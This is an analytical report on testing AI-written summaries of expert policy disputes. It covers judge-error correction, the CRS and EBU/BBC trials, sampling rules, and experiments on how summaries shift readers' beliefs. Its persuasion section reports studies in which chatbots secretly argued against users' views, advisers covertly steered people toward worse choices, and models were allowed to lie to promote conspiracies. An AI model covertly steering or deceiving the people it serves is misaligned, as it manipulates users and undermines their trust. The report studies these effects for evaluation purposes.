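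Each product also needs its own labeled sample. When Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Applying one model's correction to both produced a high-confidence result in the wrong direction. If a judge catches 80% of the errors in one product's digests and 50% in another's, it could flag 30% of each even though their true error rates are 29% and 50%.

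### Who should rate contested arguments

The correction treats human labels as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, but in a contested argument the labels may depend on whom the evaluator asks. Expert A might accept the statement "Licensing advanced models would reduce the risk, though some disagree", which is close to A's own view, but Expert B would probably call it unfair.

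The original authors know best what they claimed and how sure they were. But they also know what they meant to write, so they may fault a digest for omitting a point that isn't in the source. They may also overlook an exaggeration that helps their case. Authors should therefore rate only how the digest presents their own claims and point to the passage that supports each objection.

Supporters of each side are more likely than outsiders to notice a loaded verb or a missing reason. They may also be lenient when the slant favors them, so the evaluator should recruit equal numbers from each side and report their ratings separately. If nine of ten supporters of licensing call a digest fair and only two of ten opponents do, the 55% average hides that one side thinks the digest misrepresents it.

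Neutral experts can compare both sides, but they may be hard to find in a small field. Someone with no opinion on licensing may not know enough about electricity grids to understand Expert B's objection. Neutral experts may also lean toward the prevailing view in their field, or accept an unsupported statement because they know it is true.

A sensible arrangement is to have the authors confirm the claim list, neutral experts match it with the digest, and supporters of each side rate the framing. None of them should know which model wrote the digest or what the judge decided. If the groups label the same digests differently, the evaluator should run the correction separately with each group's labels. When one set gives an error rate of 29% and another gives 50%, the office should see both.

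## Acceptance tests in legislatures, agencies and newsrooms

Whether an office should use a tool depends on the task as well as the tool's error rate. If 29% of digests contain an error, staff might still use them to decide which reports to read first, but not as their only preparation for a hearing. Institutions that have tested AI tools have set very different standards, and their reported pass rates depend heavily on those standards.

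### The Congressional Research Service trial

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research arm of the US Congress, writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov. It published 5,407 in fiscal 2025, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). *Mix and Match*, an issue of the congressional newsletter First Branch Forecast, reports that 12 analysts write them, which would be about 450 summaries each. Thousands of bills get their summaries late or not at all.

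The Congressional Research Service (CRS) was already considering AI for the backlog in 2024. Its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House panel that year that any model would have to meet "a whole set of criteria". Politico had just begun offering subscribers AI-written bill summaries, and Newlen said that CRS had checked some examples and they "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

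On June 25, 2026, Newlen's successor, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that six models had written 3,000 summaries of about 1,000 bills in CRS's own trial. CRS employees reviewed the summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and less than 3% met the standard for publication.

Donfried said little about the method except that CRS had used free versions of popular platforms, according to First Branch Forecast. Without the prompts and scoring rules, outsiders can't tell whether a typical failure was an invented provision or an awkward sentence. They also can't tell whether the reviewers knew a model had written the summaries, or how many of the analysts' own summaries would have passed the same review.

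The age of the models is also uncertain. FedScoop describes a two-year test, but First Branch Forecast points out that Donfried's written testimony placed the testing in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. If the testimony is right, every model in the trial was at least 21 months old when Congress heard the result.

Not every model seems to have summarized every bill, since six models and 1,000 bills would give 6,000 summaries, twice as many as CRS reviewed. If the models wrote 500 each and one produced all the passing summaries, that model's pass rate could have been almost 18%. This is speculation, but Newlen, by then Acting Librarian of Congress, had told appropriators a few months earlier that the tests found "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026). An office choosing a product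 needs the pass rate for each model, because a good model's rate can be well above the combined rate.

CRS was also asking Congress for $1.6 million for AI staff and better models. A poor result for free tools supports that request, which is another reason to want the scoring rules, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### What an all-or-nothing standard does

If a summary has to meet all four criteria, it can fail because of a single weakness. Let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of summaries that meet each criterion. If meeting one criterion has no bearing on meeting the others, then

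share that passes = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If 42% of summaries passed each of four independent criteria, only about 3% (0.42⁴) would pass all four. Even if 90% passed each one, about a third would fail at least one.

In practice, the criteria are probably related, since a summary that misreads a bill may also be incoherent. An overall rate of 3% is therefore compatible with very different results on each criterion:

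| How the failures fall | Pass rate on each criterion | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every failing summary fails all four criteria | 3% | 3% |
| Failures on the four criteria are independent | 42% | 3% |
| Every failing summary fails exactly one, spread evenly | 76% | 3% |

In the first case, the models are useless for this task. In the last, most drafts have one kind of fault, which an analyst might be able to fix quickly. So an office should record the result for each criterion, even if a draft must meet all of them to pass.

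A strict standard makes sense for text that goes straight onto Congress.gov under CRS's name. It says less about whether the drafts would save time. If c is the time to check a draft, p the share that pass, and f the time to fix a draft that fails, then

average time per summary = c + (1 − p) × f

Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a summary and one hour to check a draft. If only 3% of drafts pass and the analyst rewrites the rest from scratch, the average is 1 + 0.97 × 4 = 4.9 hours per summary, which is longer than working without the model. If a failed draft takes only an hour to fix, the average is about 2 hours, or about half the original time. A trial that measures only the pass rate can't distinguish these cases, and one that measures only time saved could reward careless checking.

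### From bills to expert arguments

A bill is easier to summarize than a contested argument in some ways. It is a single text with no opposing speakers, so a model can't credit one expert with another's view. It also has no forecasts such as "10 to 20%" whose hedges a model could drop.

In another way, CRS's task is harder. Donfried explained that a bill summary also has to describe how the bill would change the law. If a bill replaces a few words in an existing statute, a model given only the bill can't explain the effect. A digest could therefore be faithful to the bill and still fail CRS's review, so the 3% is not an estimate of how often digests of expert arguments would be acceptable. RAND's test, in which AI systems judged claims about policy reports, is closer to the task of summarizing expert arguments, although the systems didn't have to write digests.

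CRS has since turned to smaller jobs for AI. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that AI could identify the bills heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarize those first. An error would put a bill in the wrong place in the queue, but a person would still write the summary. CRS plans seven such uses in its bill-summary work, according to First Branch Forecast.

A new comparison should be more informative than the old one. Legis1 reports that CRS plans to evaluate ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot throughout fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Developers will probably update all five during that time. If CRS gives every version the same bills, it can separate differences between the products from changes over time.

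### How broadcasters graded AI answers about news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used a graded scale instead of a single pass mark. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

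- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing, or whether the cited source supports the claims
- separation of opinion from fact
- editorialization, or added words that imply a view the source didn't express
- context, or whether a non-expert gets a complete answer that doesn't mislead

For each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. So 55% of the answers would pass if the broadcasters tolerated minor issues, but only 19% would pass if they didn't.

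| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. Across all four assistants, 31% of answers had a significant problem with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with context. If these problems were independent, 53% of answers would have had at least one of them (1 − 0.69 × 0.80 × 0.86). Even across all five criteria, only 45% of answers had a significant problem, so the failures tended to occur in the same answers. If CRS's failures overlapped in the same way, its models would have passed each criterion less often than the 42% that independence implies.

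Sourcing was the largest problem partly because the assistants had to find their own sources. An office that gives the model a document avoids much of that risk. Problems with context and opinion are more relevant to digests and can arise however the model gets the text. In one answer, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France segment as factual reporting. It also repeated a claim about Elon Musk from Wikipedia, which had attributed it to "some media outlets", so a reader couldn't tell whose view it was.

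A question about a changing figure produced more errors than a politically disputed one. Leaving out sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, had significant issues. The rate was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A policy office should expect problems with recent figures as well as with arguments.

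The broadcasters' journalists who judged the responses had a stake in the outcome. They were often rating how assistants used their own organizations' work, and the EBU and BBC call for publishers to have more control over that use. The journalists' knowledge of the material also qualified them to catch misattributed claims. Adding some outside journalists to the panel could have shown whether this stake affected the ratings.

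The study also reports that, in the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in research published in February 2025 to 37% in the second round, which used answers from May and June. The researchers had adapted the method in between, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% compared with 3% in the first round. Answering more questions is useful only if the answers are good. Evaluators should count refusals separately so that a product can't improve its score by declining hard questions.

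All these answers are more than a year old. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would suit products that change this quickly.

### Results that favor the tools

Some institutions are more satisfied. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and Grok to analyze the FoRGED Act, a bill to overhaul how the US military buys equipment. The models produced detailed notes, comparisons with earlier reforms and plain-language summaries, and the article calls the results promising. But one bill is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the experiment tested more than summarizing, since the models also had to predict legal challenges and suggest improvements.

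The Library of Congress, which includes CRS, has had success with narrower tasks. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026) told appropriators that AI tools for describing items in the collections had reduced manual work and improved accuracy. The Library says CRS analysts also have a tool that summarizes public comments on proposed regulations and classifies their sentiment. But a tool can be in use without being accurate, and one that sorts comments by sentiment could still miss an unusual objection.

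First Branch Forecast argues that CRS demands too much certainty, which delays useful information and drives people to other sources. Its argument is about software that finds similar bills, and it would rather show staff a confidence level for each match and let them decide. For summaries, the equivalent would be to publish a draft with a clear warning. A congressional aide with no official summary may ask a chatbot anyway, so an imperfect draft should sometimes be compared with a worse summary from a chatbot.

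That reasoning is weaker for summaries of contested arguments. An aide can check a suggested match by opening the two bills, but nothing in a summary shows that an objection was left out. People may also ignore the warning because they trust the institution that published the draft. A labeled draft is reasonable when the alternative is no summary and the original is short enough to read, but it is harder to defend when an official will see nothing else before a vote.

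### Deciding which errors block use

A policy office can adopt the strict standard for a few serious errors and a graded one for the rest. The EBU and BBC toolkit that accompanies the news study is a useful starting point, since it lists errors such as unverifiable sourcing claims and an over-confident tone. For digests of expert disputes, the levels might be:

| Level | Errors |
|---|---|
| Blocks use | A claim credited to the wrong person, a reversed position, an invented claim or quotation, a changed or missing forecast, a tentative claim stated as fact, a false consensus, or a side's main conclusion or reason left out |
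| Needs correction | A missing time limit or place, a loaded verb, an added caveat, or much less space for one side than its reasons require |
| Goes on record only | Awkward wording, or accurate background that the digest marks as added |

The original blackout digest has several blocking errors. The other 22-word version, which gives each expert's estimate and reasons, has none but still needs correction because it leaves out some details. Leaving out that both experts call the evidence thin might reasonably count as a blocking error if the digest is for a licensing decision.

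The levels that apply should depend on how the summaries will be used. An aide choosing which of 40 reports to open mainly needs to know each report's subject and conclusion. The whole first level should apply to a briefing before a hearing. If an official will quote an expert in public, someone should check the quote against the expert's original words, however well the tool did in testing.

### How many digests to check

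Suppose an office wants to be 95% confident that fewer than a share r of digests contain a blocking error. If it checks n digests and finds none, it needs

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The office can allow one failure if it checks more digests:

| Error rate to rule out | Digests to check, no failures allowed | Digests to check, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
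| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Ten good digests in a row are weak evidence that a product is reliable, since one that fails 20% of the time would still pass this test about once in nine attempts.

A test on a small sample can also reject a good product. A product with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 digests without a failure. Allowing one failure in 93 digests raises its chance of passing to 44%. An office with time to check a larger sample can allow more failures while rejecting fewer good products and accepting fewer bad ones.

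The table's figures hold only if the checker catches every blocking error. If the checker catches only 80%, ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 74 clean digests instead of 59. The digests should also come from different documents, because 59 digests of the same three reports mostly show how the model handles those three. A random selection from the office's recent reading is better than texts someone chose because they seemed interesting.

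The office should write down the limit, and what happens if a product exceeds it, before anyone sees the results. The Washington Post launched its AI podcasts even though most of the scripts had failed its internal tests. An office that sets its rule in advance can still allow a limited trial of a failing product, but it has to make the exception openly.

### When to test again

Repeating the full test after every model update or prompt change is expensive. The office can instead keep about 30 documents with confirmed claim lists and have the new version summarize them under the same conditions as the old one.

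Because both versions are tested on the same documents, the evaluator can focus on those whose result changed. If the update made no difference, a change from pass to fail should be as likely as the reverse. If eight documents go from pass to fail and one goes from fail to pass, the office should go back to the old version or repeat the full test, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. A smaller change is inconclusive, because 30 documents are too few to detect a modest decline.

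Some chat products change without an announcement, but running the 30 documents every month would catch a large change. When staff find a serious error in daily use, they should also save it and add the source document to the set, as long as the evaluator reports results for the added documents separately. Otherwise the growing share of hard cases will make the product seem to get worse.

### When a link to the source is enough

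For some claims, a link to the source can replace a check by a second person. This works best for a figure, date or quotation that the reader can confirm in one short passage. For example, if Expert A wrote that licensing would "probably" lower the risk and a digest says it "would", a reader who follows the link to Expert A's sentence will see that the digest dropped "probably".

An office's acceptance test should measure the share of links that open the exact passage supporting the claim. In the news study, Gemini credited the satirical segment to Radio France but linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer. A link to the first page of a 40-page report shouldn't count as correct, because few readers will search the rest.

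Links from a digest's statements to their sources can't show what the digest left out. Every statement in the blackout digest could link to an accurate passage, and the reader would still not learn why Expert B thinks the risk is below 2%. One remedy is to list every speaker under the digest, including those it barely mentions, with a link to the start of each speaker's argument. An aide who sees Expert B's name in the list but none of Expert B's views in the digest would then know which argument to open.

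## How summaries change readers' beliefs

A distorted digest does harm only if it changes what the reader thinks or does. The usual measure is the belief shift, which is the difference a digest makes to a reader's stated probability or policy view:

**Belief shift** = average view after reading the digest − average view in a control group

A large belief shift isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a faithful digest of a good argument should change some minds. To isolate the effect of errors, an experiment needs a control group that reads an accurate version of the same argument:

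**Effect of distortion** = average view after the digest − average view after an accurate version

Suppose staff who have read nothing about the blackout dispute put the chance of a blackout at 5% on average. Staff who read both experts in full say 7%, and staff who read the original 22-word digest say 15%. The digest shifted beliefs by 10 points, and distortion accounts for 8 of them. An experiment without the group that read both experts in full would measure the 10-point shift but couldn't show how much of it the experts' arguments justified.

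Few experiments have included an accurate version for comparison, and in most experiments the researchers chose which side the model took. The results are therefore better evidence of how much AI-written text can change readers' beliefs than of how much ordinary errors do.

### Summaries in search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms. Participants then reported their attitude to the issue, what they intended to do, and whether they supported related policies.

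The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Each figure is the shift toward the summary's stance among people who read the summary, compared with people who read none.

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | 0.27 |
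| Intended behavior | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Attitudes moved in both directions, but policy support moved significantly only when the summary stressed harms. The experiment doesn't establish that warnings change policy views more than promises do, because the difference between the two effects on policy support was not statistically significant.

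Summaries that stressed harms changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17), but position had no clear effect on policy support. Several of the effects were stronger among people who trusted AI more. Summaries that stressed benefits also had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, and this might apply to staff who cover many subjects.

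The control pages had no summary, so these figures combine the effects of extra information and one-sided presentation. A balanced summary might also have changed some views. The experiment shows that a short summary can change readers' views without any conversation, but it does not show how often real search summaries are one-sided.

### Slant that nobody asked for

The closest evidence on unintended distortion comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the 1919 Seattle General Strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or one of three by GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote one version without political instructions, one after being given liberal opinions to adopt, and one after being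 given conservative opinions to adopt. All the versions were factually accurate.

After each text, participants gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
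| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The version without political instructions moved readers half as far as the deliberately liberal one. The effect was small (d = 0.14). If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the GPT-4o version would be more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But nobody had tried to persuade these readers, and they had no reason to object to the facts.

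The liberal version shifted the views of liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, but the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's leaning and produced a less persuasive text, but they did not test this.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about digests. GPT-4o wrote about an event in general rather than condensing a particular document, so there was no source to check its balance against. Wikipedia is also not a neutral standard, and part of the difference could reflect Wikipedia's own slant or choice of details. The experiment covered only two events and one model from 2024, so the size and direction of the effect could easily be different for a digest about AI policy.

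Readers can absorb a slant while learning the facts well. In what appears to be the same experiment, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, also tested participants' memory with three factual questions about each event. People who read the GPT-4o version written without political instructions scored higher than Wikipedia readers (d = 0.48). Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also outscored them, and labeling the text as AI-written made no significant difference.

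The researchers chose questions that every version answered, so the test could not detect omissions. An office that tests its staff's comprehension of a digest could have the same problem. Everyone might correctly recall that Expert A puts the risk at 10 to 20%, but nobody would be asked about Expert B if the digest left out that expert's view.

### Do labels help?

If readers discounted AI-written text, a label might protect them from distorted summaries. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The label attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or there was no label.

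Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message, and support rose by 9.74 points on average. No group answered twice without reading a message, so some of that rise could come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. This doesn't affect the comparison of labels, since all three groups answered twice.

The AI label made almost no difference to persuasion compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to reduce persuasion by more than about 2 points. The AI label lowered the effect by 1.04 points compared with the human label, but this difference was also not significant. Older people, however, responded less well to a message labeled as AI than to one labeled as human.

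Other experiments suggest that knowing a text comes from AI can make people more receptive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model always argued the other side, but some participants thought they were talking with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies had said that an AI's position was fixed, so there was little point in trying to change it.

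Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a similar pattern in experiments by Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu. People who believed a political message came from AI were more open to the opposing view and felt less animosity toward the other side.

These results conflict with those of Gallegos and colleagues less than they appear to. Tomaino's explanation depends on people being able to argue back, which a one-way message doesn't allow. The Stanford experiments measured openness and animosity, and someone can become more open to a view without supporting it more. A digest resembles the one-way message, so labeling it as AI-written would probably change its influence very little. None of these studies found that a label made readers in general more resistant.

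### Deliberate persuasion

Much of the alarm about AI's effect on opinion comes from experiments in which researchers use a model to try to change people's minds. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Accidental distortion in a summary fits neither description, because nobody intends it, but readers can't inspect a reason that the summary left out.

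Models are very good at deliberate persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the human experts chose the issue and prepared in advance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

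A digest is probably much less persuasive than a long conversation with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage over human experts to how quickly it can produce large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. A 100-word digest has little room for the detail that makes a long conversation convincing.

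Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and had people use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks:

- The first group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally.
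- The second group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also counted how many people supported a $1,500 monthly payment, as if it were on a ballot. Covert argument moved 1% of participants toward the chatbot's side (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation moved 21% (16.9 to 24.9). These percentages are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with the 9.74-point rise that Gallegos and colleagues found on a scale of support.

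Universal basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert chatbot's conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered the argument. This rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people whom the chatbot did argue with. In a typical conversation that mentioned universal basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

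A smaller experiment in the same study more closely resembles reading a slanted digest. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favorable view or a balanced account of the pros and cons. As with a digest, participants were already paying attention to the topic, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to raise it. The favorable version made attitudes to social media more positive by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Because the control group got a balanced account, the result measures the effect of the slant separately from the effect of the information.

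| Experiment | Who chose the slant | Compared with | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | Researchers | Ordinary chatbot | 0.03 |
| Shu and colleagues, no political instructions | Nobody | Wikipedia | 0.14 |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Researchers | Balanced chatbot | 0.17 |
| Xu and colleagues, attitudes | Researchers | No summary | 0.25–0.27 |
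| Shu and colleagues, liberal version | Researchers | Wikipedia | 0.28 |
| Velez and colleagues, open argument | Researchers | Unrelated conversation | 0.36 |

A one-sided summary on a topic the reader has chosen seems to shift opinion more than a passing remark and less than a sustained argument. The topics and participants differ too much for an exact ranking, and even the same kind of conversation can have very different effects. When Velez and colleagues tested open persuasion on a separate group recruited online, it moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.815 with Claude Sonnet.

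### When the reader asks for advice

Hidden aims can have a much larger effect when people ask an AI to help them decide. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones. Some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences toward worse options by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and up to 20 points for emotional ones. Most participants still called the advisers helpful.

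This seems to contradict the tiny effect of covert argument in the eight-week experiment, but people probably care less about fitness trackers than about government payments. The participants choosing a tracker had also asked for a recommendation. An official who asks a model "Which expert is right?" is in a similar position, unlike one who asks for a summary. But staff can easily move from asking for a summary to asking who is right in the same conversation.

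Requiring accuracy reduces some of these effects. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory. They were much less able to do so when told to give only accurate information, and later corrections reversed the effect. This suggests that staff who find invented claims in digests could undo their influence by correcting them. Requiring accuracy may help less with framing, since the historical summaries changed opinions even though they were accurate.

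Changes in readers' confidence are also worth measuring, along with changes in opinion. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers had an AI try to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they made anyone more confident. A digest could similarly leave an official on the same side but less sure, and a yes-or-no question about licensing would not detect the change.

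People may even act differently without understanding the issue any better. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) had some of about 4,000 Americans talk briefly with an AI assistant about inflation. Its advice, usually to cut back, changed how their expectations about inflation affected their spending, but barely changed their uncertainty or their explanations of inflation. In a policy office, reading "experts recommend licensing" in a digest could affect a vote without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

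### Why accidental distortion is hard to isolate

Most research on distorted summaries examines the text but not its effect on readers. Alessa and colleagues measured how often summaries change a source's tone, but did not test whether those changes affect readers. They assumed so based on older psychology research. *LLM or Human? (2026)* points out that Peters and Chin-Yee's study of overgeneralized research summaries likewise did not measure whether readers trusted the results.

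Experiments on persuasion have the opposite limitation. They measure readers' views, but the researchers choose the slant and usually make it consistent, whereas accidental errors are less regular. If a model noticeably tilts one digest in five, and each tilted digest shifts its readers' views by 0.15 standard deviations in the same direction, the average effect over all digests is 0.03 standard deviations. If half the tilted digests favor licensing and half oppose it, the average is zero, even though a fifth of readers received a misleading account.

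A small average effect doesn't show that accidental distortion is harmless. A committee usually reads only one digest of a report, so the digests other offices receive can't offset the errors in its own. If many offices use the same model and it errs in the same direction each time, the errors won't cancel across offices either. Nobody knows which of these patterns is more common for contested arguments, because no experiment covered here gave one group a model's uncorrected digest of an expert dispute and another group an accurate one.

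### Do officials respond like the public?

Almost all participants so far were members of the public. Officials know more about policy and have more reason to get a decision right, which might make them harder to mislead. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared experiments run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Results from the public are therefore a reasonable first guess at how officials would respond, though his comparison did not concern AI summaries.

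A short account of research can change what officials believe and what their governments do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and updated their beliefs when they heard them. In another, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy.

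Officials may also interpret evidence in a biased way even when no model has summarized it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that people responded more to results that were better than they expected than to results that were worse, and that they gave too little weight to the results' uncertainty. If officials underuse a confidence interval they can see, a summary that keeps every hedge will help less than one might hope, and removing the hedges might change their beliefs less than it would change a more careful reader's.

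Whether a report states probabilities in numbers or words can also affect readers' decisions. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals scenarios that stated probabilities in one form or the other. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. This is the strongest reason to worry about a digest that replaces "10 to 20%" with "could", because losing the number might make an official more willing to act even if the word doesn't raise the official's estimate of the risk. The experiment used prepared scenarios, so whether a model's rewording has the same effect still needs testing.

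One experiment, *Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024), gave AI-written digests of research to people who work with policy. It recruited 366 readers in 11 countries through the mailing lists and social media accounts of the International Food Policy Research Institute. About 35% described their influence on policy as high or very high. Each person read a blog post about an academic paper. Either researchers or ChatGPT had written the post, and it came with a statement about its authorship that was true for some participants and false for others.

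When the statement named only human authors, ChatGPT's posts were 16 percentage points less likely to get a high rating for quality. When the statement said that AI had helped, the gap disappeared. Neither the real author nor the stated one significantly affected whether people planned to share the post, look up the studies it cited or use it in a decision. The groups were small, so the study may have missed modest differences in use.

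These readers apparently noticed a difference in quality, which fits the idea that policy audiences are more critical. ChatGPT's posts scored as simpler on a readability formula, yet readers found them harder to understand. But Keenan and colleagues did not ask what people believed about food policy before or after reading, and a reader can dislike a post's style and still accept its account of the evidence.

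### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested how future army officers respond to bad advice from AI. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 and who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

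In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates include many rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets were also about twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, but that information made almost no difference to the public.

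The researchers call the cadets better calibrated, meaning that their trust in AI better matches how reliable it is. The evidence for this is mostly about resisting wrong advice. Both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are hard to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds reported, they may include cases in which the advice confirmed a participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

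Military training could explain the cadets' advantage, but so could greater familiarity with AI. They scored higher on AI knowledge and experience, and they took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had become widely known. They were also students, so the result may not hold for senior officers or civilian officials.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He varied the features of an imaginary AI system and measured how much the officers trusted it for strategic decisions. Precision, some human control, non-lethal uses and international oversight all increased trust. This suggests that officers don't automatically defer to AI, but the experiment did not test whether they could tell good advice from bad.

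The cadets' result conflicts with Kertzer's conclusion that elites and the public respond in similar ways, though the tasks were very different. A cadet can check the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, and there is one correct answer. An official reading the blackout digest sees no sign that Expert B's reason is missing, and informed people would disagree about the right estimate even after reading the full exchange. The official also may not have formed a view before reading, whereas each cadet gave an answer before getting any advice.

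The harder rounds of the aircraft test were more like reading a summary, because the researchers completely hid one of the features and participants couldn't check whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds when they measured how often people followed bad advice, so the cadets' advantage comes entirely from rounds in which they could see the evidence.

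## Designing a study of policymakers' beliefs about AI and security

For digests to shift what policymakers believe about AI and security, four things have to happen:

1. Officials or their staff read a digest in place of the source.
2. The digests err in a consistent direction.
3. Readers change their views because of the error.
4. Colleagues and rival sources don't correct them.

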